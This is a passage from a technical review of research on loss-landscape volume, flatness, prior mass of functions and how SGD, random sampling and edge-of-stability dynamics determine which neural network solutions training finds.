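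A simpler explanation for the exponent N/2 may be that a random direction almost always has some component along the curved directions, even if most directions are exactly flat. For a quadratic function, the distance to the boundary in that random direction then grows as the square root of the cutoff, and raising it to the power N gives N/2. The estimator would give this exponent whether 10% or 100% of the directions curve, so the result is not evidence that the network has few flat directions.

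### The estimates for trained networks

Scherlis and Belrose estimate that the probability of drawing a network that behaves like the trained Pythia 31M from the starting distribution is about 1 in 10 to the power 360 million. This is about 12 orders of magnitude, or 39 bits, per weight, more than twice the 16 bits that a common format uses to store a weight. Either the trained weights lie far out in the tails of the starting distribution, or the estimate is much too low. The estimate could also be too high, because they measured the KL divergence on only 20 text sequences, and some networks counted as behaving like the trained one may behave differently on other text.

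The estimated volume of Pythia 31M dropped quickly at the start of training and then kept shrinking smoothly. Scherlis and Belrose had predicted this because a network that has learned more should take more bits to describe.

They also trained the 3.4-million-weight classifier with and without poisoning. At the end of training, the poisoned network had the smaller volume, whether or not they used a matrix to favour flatter directions. They found the difference on test images and on ordinary training images, where the two networks behave alike. This suggests the method can detect poor performance on new data without access to the examples that caused it.

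For much of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume. The order reversed at around 30,000 steps, when the poisoned network's performance on the poisoned examples began to diverge sharply from its performance on ordinary test images. Scherlis and Belrose explain that the poisoning slowed learning at first, so the network took less information to describe. A larger volume can therefore mean that a network has found a simpler solution or that it has learned less, so we need to compare networks that have learned the task equally well.

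Poisoned networks are also a special kind of bad solution, because they have to fit the training data and give wrong answers on many extra examples. Their weights must therefore satisfy more conditions, which might shrink the region even if the extra labels were right.

### Networks trained on more data

In the experiments described in the first section, Fan and colleagues tested this by adding correctly labelled examples instead. A network trained to classify handwritten digits from 60 images got 67.5% of test images right, while the same architecture trained on 60,000 images got 97.7% right. Using the loss on the 60 images, they found that networks trained only on those images filled far more volume than networks trained on all 60,000. Random moves from the networks trained on 60 images also went farther before reaching the cutoff than any from the other networks, so a few unusually long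 moves cannot explain the difference in volume.

Adding wrongly labelled examples equal to only 3% of the dataset made the region noticeably smaller, and shrank it more than adding the same number of correctly labelled ones. Fan and colleagues infer that most sharp minima do badly on new data and that the few that do well are hard to find without more training data.

When they measured each network on its own training set, the region also shrank as the dataset grew. For image classifiers, the longest distance r to the cutoff followed a power law in the number of examples D:

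r ∝ D^α

For one digit classifier, α was about −0.18, so a thousand times as much data made this distance about 3.5 times shorter. With roughly 235,000 weights, that reduces the estimated volume by a factor of about 10 to the power 129,000. The pattern held across three orders of magnitude in dataset size, but α depended on the cutoff. Lowering the cutoff from 0.1 to 0.01 changed α to −0.26.

Fan and colleagues also multiplied each random change to a weight by the size of the layer or filter containing that weight, to reduce the effect of rescaling. Without this scaling, the exponent was only −0.09. Because the scaling depends on each network's weights, the result is not a volume under one fixed reference measure, and differences between networks do not translate directly into probabilities. The digit classifiers ranked the same without the scaling, although the results varied more.

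The two tasks in which training sometimes ended in smaller regions were arithmetic modulo 97 and the swiss roll, in which the network classifies points arranged in a spiral. When the training set was large enough, networks trained on even larger datasets sometimes filled more volume than networks trained on that set. The differences were about as large as those between random seeds, and for the swiss roll the choice of cutoff could change which region looked larger.

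Another unexpected result came from modular arithmetic, where the volume shrank steadily during grokking. This happened between 500 and 5,000 epochs, while test accuracy rose sharply and the training loss hardly changed. Han and colleagues had found that relative flatness improved at this stage, but they measured only the last layer of a different kind of network. Whether grokking leads to a flatter solution may therefore depend on the measure.

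### Many small regions

Fan and colleagues argue that the two exceptions don't refute the idea that training favours larger volumes, because many small regions of one type can together have more volume than a single large region of another. For example, 10⁵⁰ regions that are each 10⁴⁰ times smaller than the large one have 10¹⁰ times its volume in total.

This is a reasonable defence, but it weakens the positive results too. If many small regions can together fill more volume than a few large ones, we cannot tell which type of solution fills more volume in total from the fact that training ended in the larger of two regions. Fan and colleagues did not count the regions. Pakman and colleagues avoid the problem by estimating the total volume of all weight settings with a given training and test accuracy, in networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1.

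### What straight lines miss

In the two-weight network with a cutoff of 0.005, the low-loss strip is infinitely long, but straight lines from (1, 1) reach an area of only about 0.24 because the strip curves away from them. Fan and colleagues calculate that this area is the same starting from any rescaled copy of (1, 1), since rescaling turns straight lines into straight lines. They leave open whether this holds in larger networks. It generally does not, because rescaling changes a region's volume unless the two layers have the same number of weights.

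Using the starting distribution makes the estimate depend even more on the starting point here. If both weights are drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, the whole strip has a probability of about 1.3%, and the part that straight lines from (1, 1) can reach has about 1.1%. The part reachable from (10, 0.1) has a probability of about 10⁻⁸. Better sampling of directions cannot fix this, because the missing part lies outside the region that the method measures.

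Bae and Jeong (2026), in *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks*, estimate what share of the weight settings at a fixed distance from the trained network has a low loss. Their method doesn't need straight lines. Because low-loss settings are rare, they start with many random settings at that distance and gradually favor those with a low loss, copying the best ones and letting the copies move. They checked the method on a single-layer classifier with 40 to 320 weights, and the estimates approached a separate theoretical result as the number of weights grew.

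They then applied it to networks with about 2,500 weights. When many training labels were random, the share of low-loss weights fell steeply close to the trained network and then rose again at intermediate distances. A search that stops where the loss first crosses the cutoff cannot detect such a rise. However, this method also counts low-loss weights that belong to other regions, and it has no strict cutoff. In one experiment, the weights it counted at the largest distance classified only about 60% of the training examples correctly.

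Scherlis and Belrose acknowledge that nobody knows how far the estimates for large networks are from the true volumes. They suggest checking them with a slower method that would combine the results of many runs of Langevin sampling, the technique used to estimate the local learning coefficient. Physicists already use a similar approach to measure basins of attraction, which Ballard, Das and colleagues (2017) describe in *Perspective*. The physicists' approach takes a lot of computation because each step of the random walk requires a complete minimization to check that the walk is still inside the basin. In a neural network, that would mean a full training run at every step.

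## Comparing flatness and volume with how often training finds a function

Even an exact volume for the region around one trained network would not show how often training ends there. To find out, researchers train many networks from random starts and compare them with randomly sampled weights that fit the same data. The two groups agree closely in some experiments and differ widely in others. The amount of training data and how strongly prior mass favours a few functions seem to matter most.

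### Three versions of the volume hypothesis

In the strongest version that Scherlis and Belrose describe, training draws weights from the Bayesian posterior. The probability density of ending at the weights w is then proportional to

p(w) · exp(−L(w)),

where p(w) is the density of the starting distribution and L(w) is here the total loss over all training examples. Two points with the same loss and the same starting density would be equally likely end points. Langevin dynamics, the noisy sampler used to estimate the local learning coefficient, satisfies this in principle, but a large network would need an unrealistically long run.

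Scherlis and Belrose defend the weaker version from the first section, which only requires that training end in each separate low-loss region with probability proportional to that region's prior measure.

Mingard and colleagues test a version about functions, in which SGD finds a function f with probability close to P(f)/P(S). This leaves open which weights training reaches among those that compute f. It also differs from the version about regions, since functions and regions do not match one to one.

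The strongest version can be exactly true for a linear model. Suppose the output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, both weights start as draws from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and the only training example has the input (1, 1) and the target 1. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount until they add up to 1, so w₁ − w₂ keeps its starting value. If we instead draw weights at random and keep only the pairs that add up to 1, w₁ − w₂ also has its starting distribution, because the sum and the difference of two such draws are independent. Both methods therefore give the same distribution of solutions.

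The agreement disappears if the second weight starts with a standard deviation of 3. Random pairs that fit the example now average (0.1, 0.9), because the more variable weight usually accounts for most of the sum. Gradient descent still changes both weights equally, so its solutions average (0.5, 0.5). For the new input (1, 0), the average prediction is 0.1 with random sampling and 0.5 with gradient descent. There is no general guarantee that the two methods agree for networks with hidden layers, so researchers have to test whether they do.

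### Estimating both probabilities

In their main experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units to tell even from odd handwritten digits. The training set had 10,000 images. They defined a function by the labels it gives to 100 other images, which allows 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, possible functions. They trained the network a million times and counted how often each list of 100 labels appeared.

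They could not estimate the posterior by drawing random weights until some fitted, because a random network would almost never label 10,000 images correctly. Instead, they used a Gaussian process, which describes the network's outputs directly. In a very wide network with random weights, each output is a sum of many small contributions, so it follows a bell curve. The outputs for a list of images follow a joint bell curve, and this description is exact when the layers are infinitely wide. The calculation has three steps:

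1. Use the architecture to calculate how strongly the outputs for each pair of images are correlated.
2. Condition the joint distribution on the training labels, coded as +1 and −1. This gives a new joint bell curve for the outputs on the 100 test images.
3. Draw outputs from this distribution, convert positive ones to one label and the rest to the other, and count how often each list of labels appears.

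Mingard and colleagues drew a million lists in this way. The second step favours outputs close to +1 or −1, which is stricter than requiring every label to be right, so the result is not exactly P(f)/P(S). For networks trained on cross-entropy, they conditioned on correct labels alone, but this required a further approximation. The agreement was looser in that case, and they suspect the approximation is why.

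### How closely the probabilities agree

For the functions that appeared most often, the two probabilities usually differed by less than a factor of ten. This is close agreement, given that the average function that fits the training set has a posterior probability of about 10⁻³⁰. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the total under both methods. The two samples shared 913 functions, which accounted for 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the posterior draws. The other 2.3% of training runs, about 23,000, ended at functions that the posterior sample did not contain.

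The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior. If training were equally likely to find every function that fits the training data, more than half of its results would have 47 to 53 errors on the 100 test images. Only about one in 10²⁵ of these functions has three errors or fewer. SGD and the posterior therefore both concentrate on an extremely small set of accurate functions.

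Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement with other optimizers, with convolutional networks trained on images of clothing, and with a recurrent network trained on film reviews. They also changed the architecture by adding max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest signal in each small patch of an image. This raised both the posterior probability of the most accurate function and how often the optimizer Adam found it. This is better evidence than a correlation within one architecture, because when the network's prior changed, what training found changed to match.

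However, much of the agreement on the 913 shared functions may arise because SGD and the posterior tend to mislabel the same images. Mingard and colleagues observe that errors on different test images are roughly independent. If a method mislabels one image in 10% of cases and another in 5%, it mislabels both in about 0.5%. The probability of any list of labels then follows from 100 error rates, one for each image, so the 913 functions are not 913 independent confirmations.

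The comparison also covers only common functions, because a million training runs are too few to estimate probabilities far below one in a million. Mingard and colleagues calculated that a function's posterior probability falls by many orders of magnitude as its number of errors increases, but they can only conjecture that SGD follows the same pattern for functions with many errors.

### Where the agreement weakens

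The agreement was much weaker when Mingard and colleagues gave 20% of the training images random labels. The average test error was then 13.4% for SGD and 5.8% for the posterior. Functions that appeared in both samples still made up 99.3% of the posterior draws, but only 24.3% of the training runs ended at one of these functions.

Their explanation is that random labels make the posterior less steep. Among functions on 100 test images, 100 have exactly one error and 4,950 have two. The functions with one error have more total probability only if each is, on average, more than 50 times as probable as a function with two errors. When the advantage per function is smaller, the functions with more errors dominate because there are more of them, and differences in volume no longer outweigh the optimizer's biases.

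Training settings cause smaller differences, which are minor on a scale of many orders of magnitude but can more than double the test error. With Adam and cross-entropy, the average test error was 1.13% for batches of 32, 2.20% for batches of 128 and 2.67% for batches of 512. Raising the learning rate fourfold for the largest batches reduced the error to 2.14%. With squared loss, larger batches gave lower error. P(f)/P(S) cannot predict any of these changes because it does not depend on batch size or learning rate.

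Scherlis and Belrose suggest that adaptive optimizers such as Adam often do worse on new data because they partly cancel the architecture's preference for simple functions. Mingard and colleagues' experiments show little sign of that. The results of four adaptive optimizers all correlated well with the posterior. One of them, Adagrad, had an average error of 1.53%, below SGD's 1.88%, though the Adagrad networks were trained for 64 more epochs after they fitted the data.

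### The objection to infinite width

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that the Gaussian process approximation requires infinitely wide layers and so does not apply to practical networks. Pakman and colleagues make the same point. Mingard and colleagues chose wide layers to reduce the problem and cite earlier work in which the approximation gave accurate values of P(f) for finite networks. They also cite Wenzel and colleagues, who sampled the posterior of finite networks by Monte Carlo and found larger differences from SGD.

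An accurate prior does not guarantee an accurate posterior, because the posterior depends on the tiny fraction of random networks that label all 10,000 training images correctly. A small error for typical networks could become a large one for these rare ones, and nobody can check this by randomly sampling the real network's weights with that many images. The results are therefore good evidence that SGD on a wide network resembles the posterior of an infinitely wide one, but weaker evidence about the volume each function occupies in the actual network.

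### Flatness and prior mass for the same functions

Zhang and colleagues compared flatness with prior mass directly. They estimated P(f) for the functions of seven binary digits from the first section, using 100 million random networks with two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units each. They then took the 1,000 functions that SGD found most often and measured the sharpness of the trained networks.

Functions with a larger prior mass P(f) generally had flatter minima. The constant functions, which give the same answer for every input, had the flattest minima and the largest prior mass. But the functions fell into two bands, depending on whether they had an even or odd number of exceptions to their usual answer, so functions with similar prior mass could differ in flatness. Most of the 1,000 functions were nearly constant, so the experiment supports a link between flatness and prior mass among very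 simple functions but does not show whether it holds for more complex ones. It also cannot test performance on new data, because the training set contained all 128 possible inputs.

Zhang and colleagues trained networks to sort 500 images of digits into 0–4 and 5–9, and 5,000 photographs into cars and cats. To get networks that fitted these images but differed in test error, they added varying numbers of wrongly labelled images to the training data. They estimated P(f) with a Gaussian process, using the labels that each network gave to the training and test images. In networks trained with SGD, log P(f) correlated closely with test error, while flatness correlated with it only loosely.

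The difference was larger with other optimizers. Zhang and colleagues repeated the digit experiment with Adam and with Entropy-SGD, which adds a term to the training objective to favour flat regions. Test accuracy hardly changed, and log P(f) predicted it as well as before, but flatness no longer predicted it. Flatness also stopped predicting test accuracy when a small network was trained on the photographs with Adam. Adam weakened the relationship less for ResNet-50, so the size of the effect depends on the architecture.

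These results favour P(f) over flatness as a predictor of accuracy. They do not show how often training finds each function, because the wrongly labelled images push training toward functions it would otherwise almost never reach.

Zhang and colleagues rescaled a network by a factor of 5.9 about 500 epochs after it had fitted its training images, and tracked both sharpness and P(f). Sharpness jumped at once, while P(f) stayed the same. The steep gradients then pushed the weights out of the region that fits the data, and P(f) rose briefly because the network moved to functions with more prior mass. After further training, the network returned to almost the same function and its sharpness fell again. In another run, sharpness jumped and fell without any change in P(f).

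### Drawing weights until they fit

For small training sets, a method called guess and check can sample the posterior of a real network without a Gaussian process. It draws random weights until a draw classifies every training example correctly, so it finds each function with probability P(f)/P(S).

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) compared SGD with methods that use no gradients, including guess and check. They found comparable test accuracy with few training examples, and concluded that networks can generalize without any special bias from gradient descent.

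Peleg and Hein traced part of this result to the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each weight uniformly between −1 and 1, a much wider range than usual. Weights this large produce large outputs, so the loss is close to zero and the gradients almost vanish as soon as SGD classifies every example correctly. Training then stops with the boundary between the classes very close to some training examples.

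Peleg and Hein tested this with 2,000 networks for each method, trained on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With weights between −1 and 1, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. With a standard choice of smaller starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess and check stayed about the same.

This directly shows that prior mass does not determine what training finds. The ReLU networks have no biases, so multiplying all the weights in a layer by a positive number leaves every label unchanged. Drawing the weights from a narrower range therefore does not change the prior mass of any labelling, yet SGD's accuracy rose by almost 13 percentage points when the range was narrowed.

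Peleg and Hein have some evidence that lower loss does not fully explain why SGD is more accurate than guess and check. SGD keeps lowering the loss after the labels are right, while guess and check accepts the first network that fits. They compared the losses after normalizing each network's outputs by how steeply those outputs change with the input, so that larger weights alone could not lower the loss. After only one epoch, the normalized losses of the SGD networks were similar to those from guess and check, but SGD was still more accurate at the same normalized loss.

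They also started SGD from networks that guess and check had found, which already fitted the training data. Further training almost always raised the test accuracy, and the final networks were about as good as those trained from ordinary random starts. With so few examples, SGD finds networks that do well on new data even though they fill only a small share of the volume that fits the training set.

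Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training examples because much larger sets would have required drawing too many random networks. Labels chosen by coin flips match 32 two-class examples about once in four billion tries. Random networks do better than coin flips when the correct labelling is simple, but the number of draws needed still grows roughly exponentially with the number of examples.

### Estimating volume for larger training sets

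Methods from statistical physics can estimate how much volume a rare type of network fills without relying on random draws to find one. In this literature, the entropy of a type of network is the logarithm of its volume. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) applied these methods to a small network that separates points arranged in spirals. Among networks with no training errors or very low training loss, the types that filled the most volume had very high test accuracy.

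In *High-entropy advantage in neural networks’ generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended this to several tasks. They used simulation techniques from molecular dynamics to estimate the volume at each combination of training loss and test performance. At low training loss, the networks that filled the most volume generally did better on new data than networks trained with SGD or similar methods.

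This result supports the volume hypothesis's claim that networks which do well on new data fill most of the low-loss volume, but it counts against the claim that SGD chooses networks in proportion to volume. If it did so, its networks would do as well as the typical ones. When the typical networks do better, SGD must be favouring networks that are worse than typical.

Pakman and colleagues tried to explain why Peleg and Hein found random sampling worse than SGD while Yang and colleagues found typical networks as good or better. They noticed that Peleg and Hein had used very small training sets and Yang and colleagues much larger ones. To test training sets of sizes in between, they used networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. This restriction makes the number of possible networks finite, so volume is a count, and layers can't be rescaled.

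They still could not check all 2⁷⁶⁰⁰⁰ or so possibilities. They used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which estimates the number g(A, Q) of networks with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q:

1. Start with the same value of g for every pair of accuracies, and with a random network.
2. Propose flipping a few of the weights, and calculate the accuracies of the changed network.
3. Accept the change with probability g(old pair)/g(new pair), or always if this ratio is above 1. The walk therefore tends to leave common pairs and move to rare ones.
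4. Multiply g for the current pair by a factor greater than 1, which makes a return to that pair less likely.
5. Once the walk has visited all pairs about equally often, reduce the factor and repeat from step 2 until it is close to 1.

The final values of g show how common each test accuracy is among networks that fit every training example. The counts fall so quickly on either side of the peak that randomly sampling these networks would almost always give a test accuracy near the peak. Some of the estimates took more than 600 hours.

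For their base network, Pakman and colleagues compared this peak with the average accuracy after gradient descent on the full training set. The last column shows the error of random sampling divided by the error of gradient descent.

| Images | Training examples | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Gap in points | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
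| Digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| Digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

The gap was smaller at 600 examples than at 30 for all three architectures and both kinds of images, whether training used full-batch gradient descent or SGD. The decline was not always steady. For a deeper network on digits, the gap to gradient descent fell from 25.7 points at 30 examples to 8.3 at 300, but rose to 12.6 at 600.

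Gradient-based training was still ahead by at least 5 percentage points in every case. For digits, random sampling made 1.7 times as many mistakes as gradient descent when both had 30 examples, and 2.2 times as many when both had 600. The gap in percentage points shrank there partly because both methods made fewer mistakes. For clothing, both the gap and the ratio fell, which is stronger evidence that the methods become more alike.

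The results of Mingard and colleagues fit the same trend. The agreement between SGD and the posterior became much tighter as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images, and at 10,000 images the posterior had a slightly lower test error than SGD. But these networks had ordinary weights and a different task, and the posterior was for infinitely wide networks. Nobody has tested a single network on training sets ranging from 16 examples, where guess and check works, to 10,000. Pakman and colleagues also caution that their networks are smaller than modern ones and, unlike them, have binary weights.

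### Why more data helps random sampling

Pakman and colleagues describe an argument, based on work by Berchenko and by Buzaglo and colleagues, for why random sampling improves with more data. Suppose random weights compute the correct function with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰. A function that is wrong on 5% of inputs fits m random training examples with probability 0.95ᵐ. For 1,000 examples this is about 10⁻²², so the wrong functions that fit can together have far more prior probability than the correct function. For 5,000 examples it is about 10⁻¹¹¹. On average, the functions that fit despite an error of 5% or more then have at most this much total prior probability. This is far less than 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so a randomly drawn function that fits will almost certainly have an error below 5%.

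The same reasoning gives a bound for a single function. Zhang and colleagues cite a theorem that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of m training examples, every function f that fits them has an error of at most

(ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / m.

With P(f) = 10⁻¹⁰⁰, 5,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the error is at most 4.7%. The bound applies to f no matter how it was found, whether by SGD or by random sampling.

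If the correct function has enough prior mass and SGD also learns the task, both methods should eventually approach perfect accuracy, closing the gap between them. This would happen even if volume had no effect on which functions SGD finds. A shrinking gap shows that gradient descent becomes less necessary for good performance as data grow, but it is only weak evidence that SGD favors functions by their volume.

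### The effects of width and depth

If architecture were the main reason networks generalize, widening or deepening a network should affect random sampling and gradient descent similarly. Peleg and Hein found this for depth but not for width. On their small training sets, SGD became more accurate as networks became wider, while random sampling hardly changed. Adding layers made random sampling less accurate, and SGD either became less accurate too or stayed the same.

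Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied the question in matrix factorization, where a model represents an unknown matrix as a product of several others. They proved that guess and check generalizes worse as these matrices become wider, and then does worse than gradient descent. They also proved that it generalizes better as the number of matrices grows.

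The studies do not agree on how random sampling responds:

| Study | Wider networks | Deeper networks |
|---|---|---|
| Peleg and Hein | Little change | Worse |
| Alexander and colleagues | Worse | Better |
| Pakman and colleagues | Slightly better in five of six comparisons | Mixed |
| *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* | Not tested | Better |

Yang and colleagues found that typical networks had a larger advantage over trained ones when the networks were narrow, and Pakman and colleagues note that in one of the tasks the advantage disappeared once the network was wide enough. This counts somewhat against a volume explanation of large models, which are usually wide. But the tasks, training sets and reference measures differ so much between these studies that we can't safely extend any of the trends to another architecture.

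The choice of normalization can reverse the trend with width. Chiang and colleagues divided the outputs of sampled networks by the size of the weights and found that wider networks did better at equal loss. When Peleg and Hein used their own normalization, wider networks did worse at equal loss. Peleg and Hein therefore base their conclusions on plain test accuracy, which needs no normalization.

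### Equal accuracy and equal probability

Suppose SGD always mislabels the first two of 100 test images, and random sampling always mislabels the last two. Both have an accuracy of 98%, but they never find the same function. Equal average accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for SGD to match the posterior.

In Mingard and colleagues' experiments, comparing average test errors would have ranked the posterior and the neural tangent kernel in the wrong order. The neural tangent kernel is a theory of how gradient descent behaves in infinitely wide networks with infinitely small steps. Functions sampled from it had an average test error of 1.69%, which is closer to SGD's 1.88% than the posterior's 1.61%. But those functions accounted for only 65.8% of the SGD runs, whereas functions sampled from the posterior accounted for 97.7%.

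Networks with the same accuracy can also respond differently to further training. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compared networks that solved modular arithmetic tasks, some sampled by volume and others trained with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. After memorizing new, noisy data, the sampled networks still got about 95% of the original test examples right, while the trained networks fell to about 75%. If AdamW found networks in proportion to their volume, the two groups should have behaved alike.

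Counting individual functions is a stricter test, but it becomes impractical as the number of test images grows. Mingard and colleagues estimate that doubling the number of images requires roughly squaring the number of training runs, so going from 100 images to 200 would raise the number of runs from a million to about 10¹². With a short list of test images, each "function" counted is a group of functions that agree on those images but may differ on other inputs. To measure how often training finds one of two solutions, the list has to include images on which they give different answers. Otherwise, SGD and the posterior can match perfectly on the list and still differ in how often they produce each solution.

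## Accounting for the optimizer: starting point, step size and noise

The probability that training finds a given region or function depends on the coordinates in which the optimizer takes its steps, the starting weights, the step size and the noise in the gradients. The volume of the region and the prior mass of the function do not depend on how training moves through weight space.

### The same model in different coordinates

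The linear model from the previous section has output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and one training example, which it fits whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1. The loss is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)², so its slope is the same for both weights. Gradient descent from (0, 0) raises them equally and ends at (0.5, 0.5).

If we now write w₁ as 10u and train u and w₂ instead, the model can compute the same functions and starts from the same one. But a change in u has ten times the effect on the output of an equal change in w₂, so the gradient is ten times as large in u, and u moves ten times as far as w₂. Since w₁ is 10u, it moves a hundred times as far as w₂, and training ends with (w₁, w₂) at about (0.99, 0.01). For the new input (1, 0), the original model predicts 0.5 and this one predicts 0.99. With Adam, which divides each gradient by its typical size, u and w₂ would move equally far, and training would end at about (0.91, 0.09).

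Flatness does not distinguish between these solutions, because the Hessian has the same eigenvalues at every one. The eigenvalues are 2 and 0 in the original weights, and 101 and 0 in the new coordinates.

Prior mass does not predict the difference either. Suppose we draw the starting values of w₁ and w₂ from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, which gives u a standard deviation of 0.1. Among random draws that fit the example, the average value of (w₁, w₂) is (0.5, 0.5) in either coordinate system. Gradient descent on w₁ and w₂ gives the same average, but gradient descent on u and w₂ gives (0.99, 0.01). To make the two runs agree, we would have to convert the update rule as well as the starting distribution, by giving u a step size one hundredth that of w₂.

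A measure that is the same in all coordinates cannot determine by itself how likely training is to find a solution, because that likelihood can change with the coordinates in which gradient descent runs. The measure can help predict the likelihood only when combined with the starting distribution and the update rule, both expressed in the same coordinates.

### What the starting weights determine

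In the two-weight network with weights a and b, descent with very small steps keeps a² − b² at its starting value, c. At a minimum ab = 1, and the sharpness is a² + b². Since (a² + b²)² = (a² − b²)² + 4a²b², the final sharpness is

√(c² + 4).

Starting from (3, 0.1), c is 8.99, and training ends at about (3.02, 0.33) with a sharpness of 9.21. Starting from (0.5, 0.4), c is 0.09, and training ends at about (1.02, 0.98) with a sharpness of 2.002. Both runs find the function max(x, 0) and fit the same example perfectly. The difference in sharpness comes from where they started and is not evidence of how likely training was to find that function.

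### Why large steps rule out sharp minima

Near a minimum, the slope along an eigenvector of the Hessian is the curvature h times the distance x from the minimum. A step of size η therefore changes x to

x − ηhx = (1 − ηh)x.

The distance shrinks if 1 − ηh lies between −1 and 1, which for positive h means h is below 2/η. Above that limit, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away on the other side. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with curvatures of 20 and 1. At a step size of 0.09, each step multiplies the distance in the steep direction by −0.8, so about 1% of it remains after 20 steps. At a step size of 0.11, the factor is −1.2, and the distance grows 38-fold after 20 steps.

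Larger steps also break the conservation law. In the two-weight network, one step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²r², where r = ab − 1 is the current error, so large errors reduce the imbalance between the weights. With a step size of 0.25, the sharpness limit is 8, so descent from (3, 0.1) can no longer settle at the copy with sharpness 9.21. The output swings above and below its target for several steps, and the imbalance falls from 8.99 to about 5.75. Training ends at about (2.43, 0.41), where the sharpness is 6.1.

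This endpoint is well below the limit of 8. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) notes that such a gap is common in matrix factorization and two-layer networks, whereas deep networks often end just below the limit.

The stability limit applies to raw sharpness, measured in the coordinates in which the optimizer takes its steps. Adaptive sharpness is 2 at every minimum of the two-weight network, so we can't use it to determine which copies a given step size allows. We can use raw sharpness for this because it changes under rescaling, which is also why it explains performance poorly.

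Stability and volume can also favour different minima. Suppose minimum A has one curvature of 500 and 999 curvatures of 1, while minimum B has a thousand curvatures of 100. Under the quadratic approximation, A's low-loss region has more than 10⁹⁹⁸ times the volume of B's. But with a step size of 0.01, gradient descent is stable only where every curvature is below 200, so it can settle at B but not at A.

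### Training at the edge of stability

Cohen and colleagues found that when every step uses the full training set, the sharpness usually rises to the limit of 2/η. They observed this in a network with two hidden layers trained on 5,000 images. At a step size of 0.01, where the limit is 200, the weights then began to swing back and forth along the top eigenvector with growing amplitude, and after about 215 steps the loss jumped. But training did not diverge. The loss resumed falling, unevenly, while the sharpness hovered at or just above 200. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability.

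They also showed that the step size limited the sharpness. When they cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 in the middle of training, the sharpness immediately began to rise again and continued until it reached the new limit of 300. With infinitely small steps, the sharpness of one image classifier rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. Ordinary gradient descent would need steps below about 0.0009 to follow that path without becoming unstable. The rise was smaller in wider or shallower networks and on easier tasks.

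At the edge of stability, the final sharpness mostly reflects the optimizer's settings. Without momentum, runs with step sizes η of 0.01 and 0.02 will have sharpness near 200 and 100, whatever functions they find. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, changes the sharpness limit. At a momentum of 0.9, the limit is 3.8/η for the standard version and about 1.36/η for Nesterov's, so runs with the same step size can differ almost threefold in sharpness.

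The limit is less exact than these experiments suggest. In *The Road Taken*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained a five-layer network on images with 13 full-batch optimizers at five step sizes each. They divided the sharpness by each optimizer's limit, accounting for its momentum and gradient scaling. For plain gradient descent, the ratio rose from 0.90 at the smallest step size to 1.62 at the largest. Adam's ratio stayed close to 1, but Adagrad's reached 21.

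Lee and Lee attribute the excess to the direction of the steps. The limit assumes that the optimizer moves along the top eigenvector. An optimizer that moves mostly in other directions can tolerate a higher top curvature. They propose a ratio based on the curvature along the actual step, and its typical value never rose much above 1. But this ratio is below 1 exactly when a step in a downhill direction lowers the loss, so its typical value will be below 1 in any run that makes progress on most steps. The ratio describes training more consistently than the top eigenvalue does, but it does not predict which minima the optimizer cannot reach.

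*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) derives a differential equation for the optimizer's path with the oscillations averaged out. The equation predicted the long-run path of several networks with high numerical accuracy. The theory covers training without random batches.

### Step size and batch size in language models

Random batches can make the limit stricter. Suppose that along one direction, half the training examples have curvature 0 and the other half have curvature 20. The average curvature is 10, so full-batch descent is stable up to a step size of 0.2. With one random example per step, a step size of 0.15 multiplies the displacement from the minimum by either 1 or −2, so the distance grows over time. Here SGD is stable only up to a step size of 0.1. If the curvature differs enough between examples, SGD can leave a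 minimum where full-batch descent would stay.

Two recent studies tested whether language models train near such a limit. Both replaced the loss at a checkpoint with a quadratic approximation and checked which settings made training on that approximation diverge. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* covered models with up to 787 million weights. Negative curvature made training on the approximation diverge at every step size, because the factor 1 − ηh is always above 1 when h is negative. After the researchers corrected for this, training on the approximation was stable at most checkpoints with the step size used in the real run, but diverged with slightly larger ones. The step size was no longer close to the limit once it had become small late in training, or when the batches were small.

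*A Defense of the Quadratic Model* disputes the finding about small batches. The earlier study simulated at most 50 steps, which covers very little text when each batch is small. The later study simulated a tenth of the training run for a model with 150 million weights, and varied both batch size and step size. It found that most of training happened within a factor of two of the limit at every batch size. For small and medium batches, stability depended on the ratio of step size to batch size, which indicates that noise was the cause. For large batches, it depended on step size alone.

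The second study ran longer simulations, which are better suited to detecting slow instability, but it tested only one model size and had to remove the 1% of text sequences with the most extreme curvature. Both studies used variants of Adam, so the relevant curvature is measured in Adam's metric. The raw top eigenvalue of a language model's Hessian does not show how close training is to the limit.

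### Noise that samples in proportion to volume

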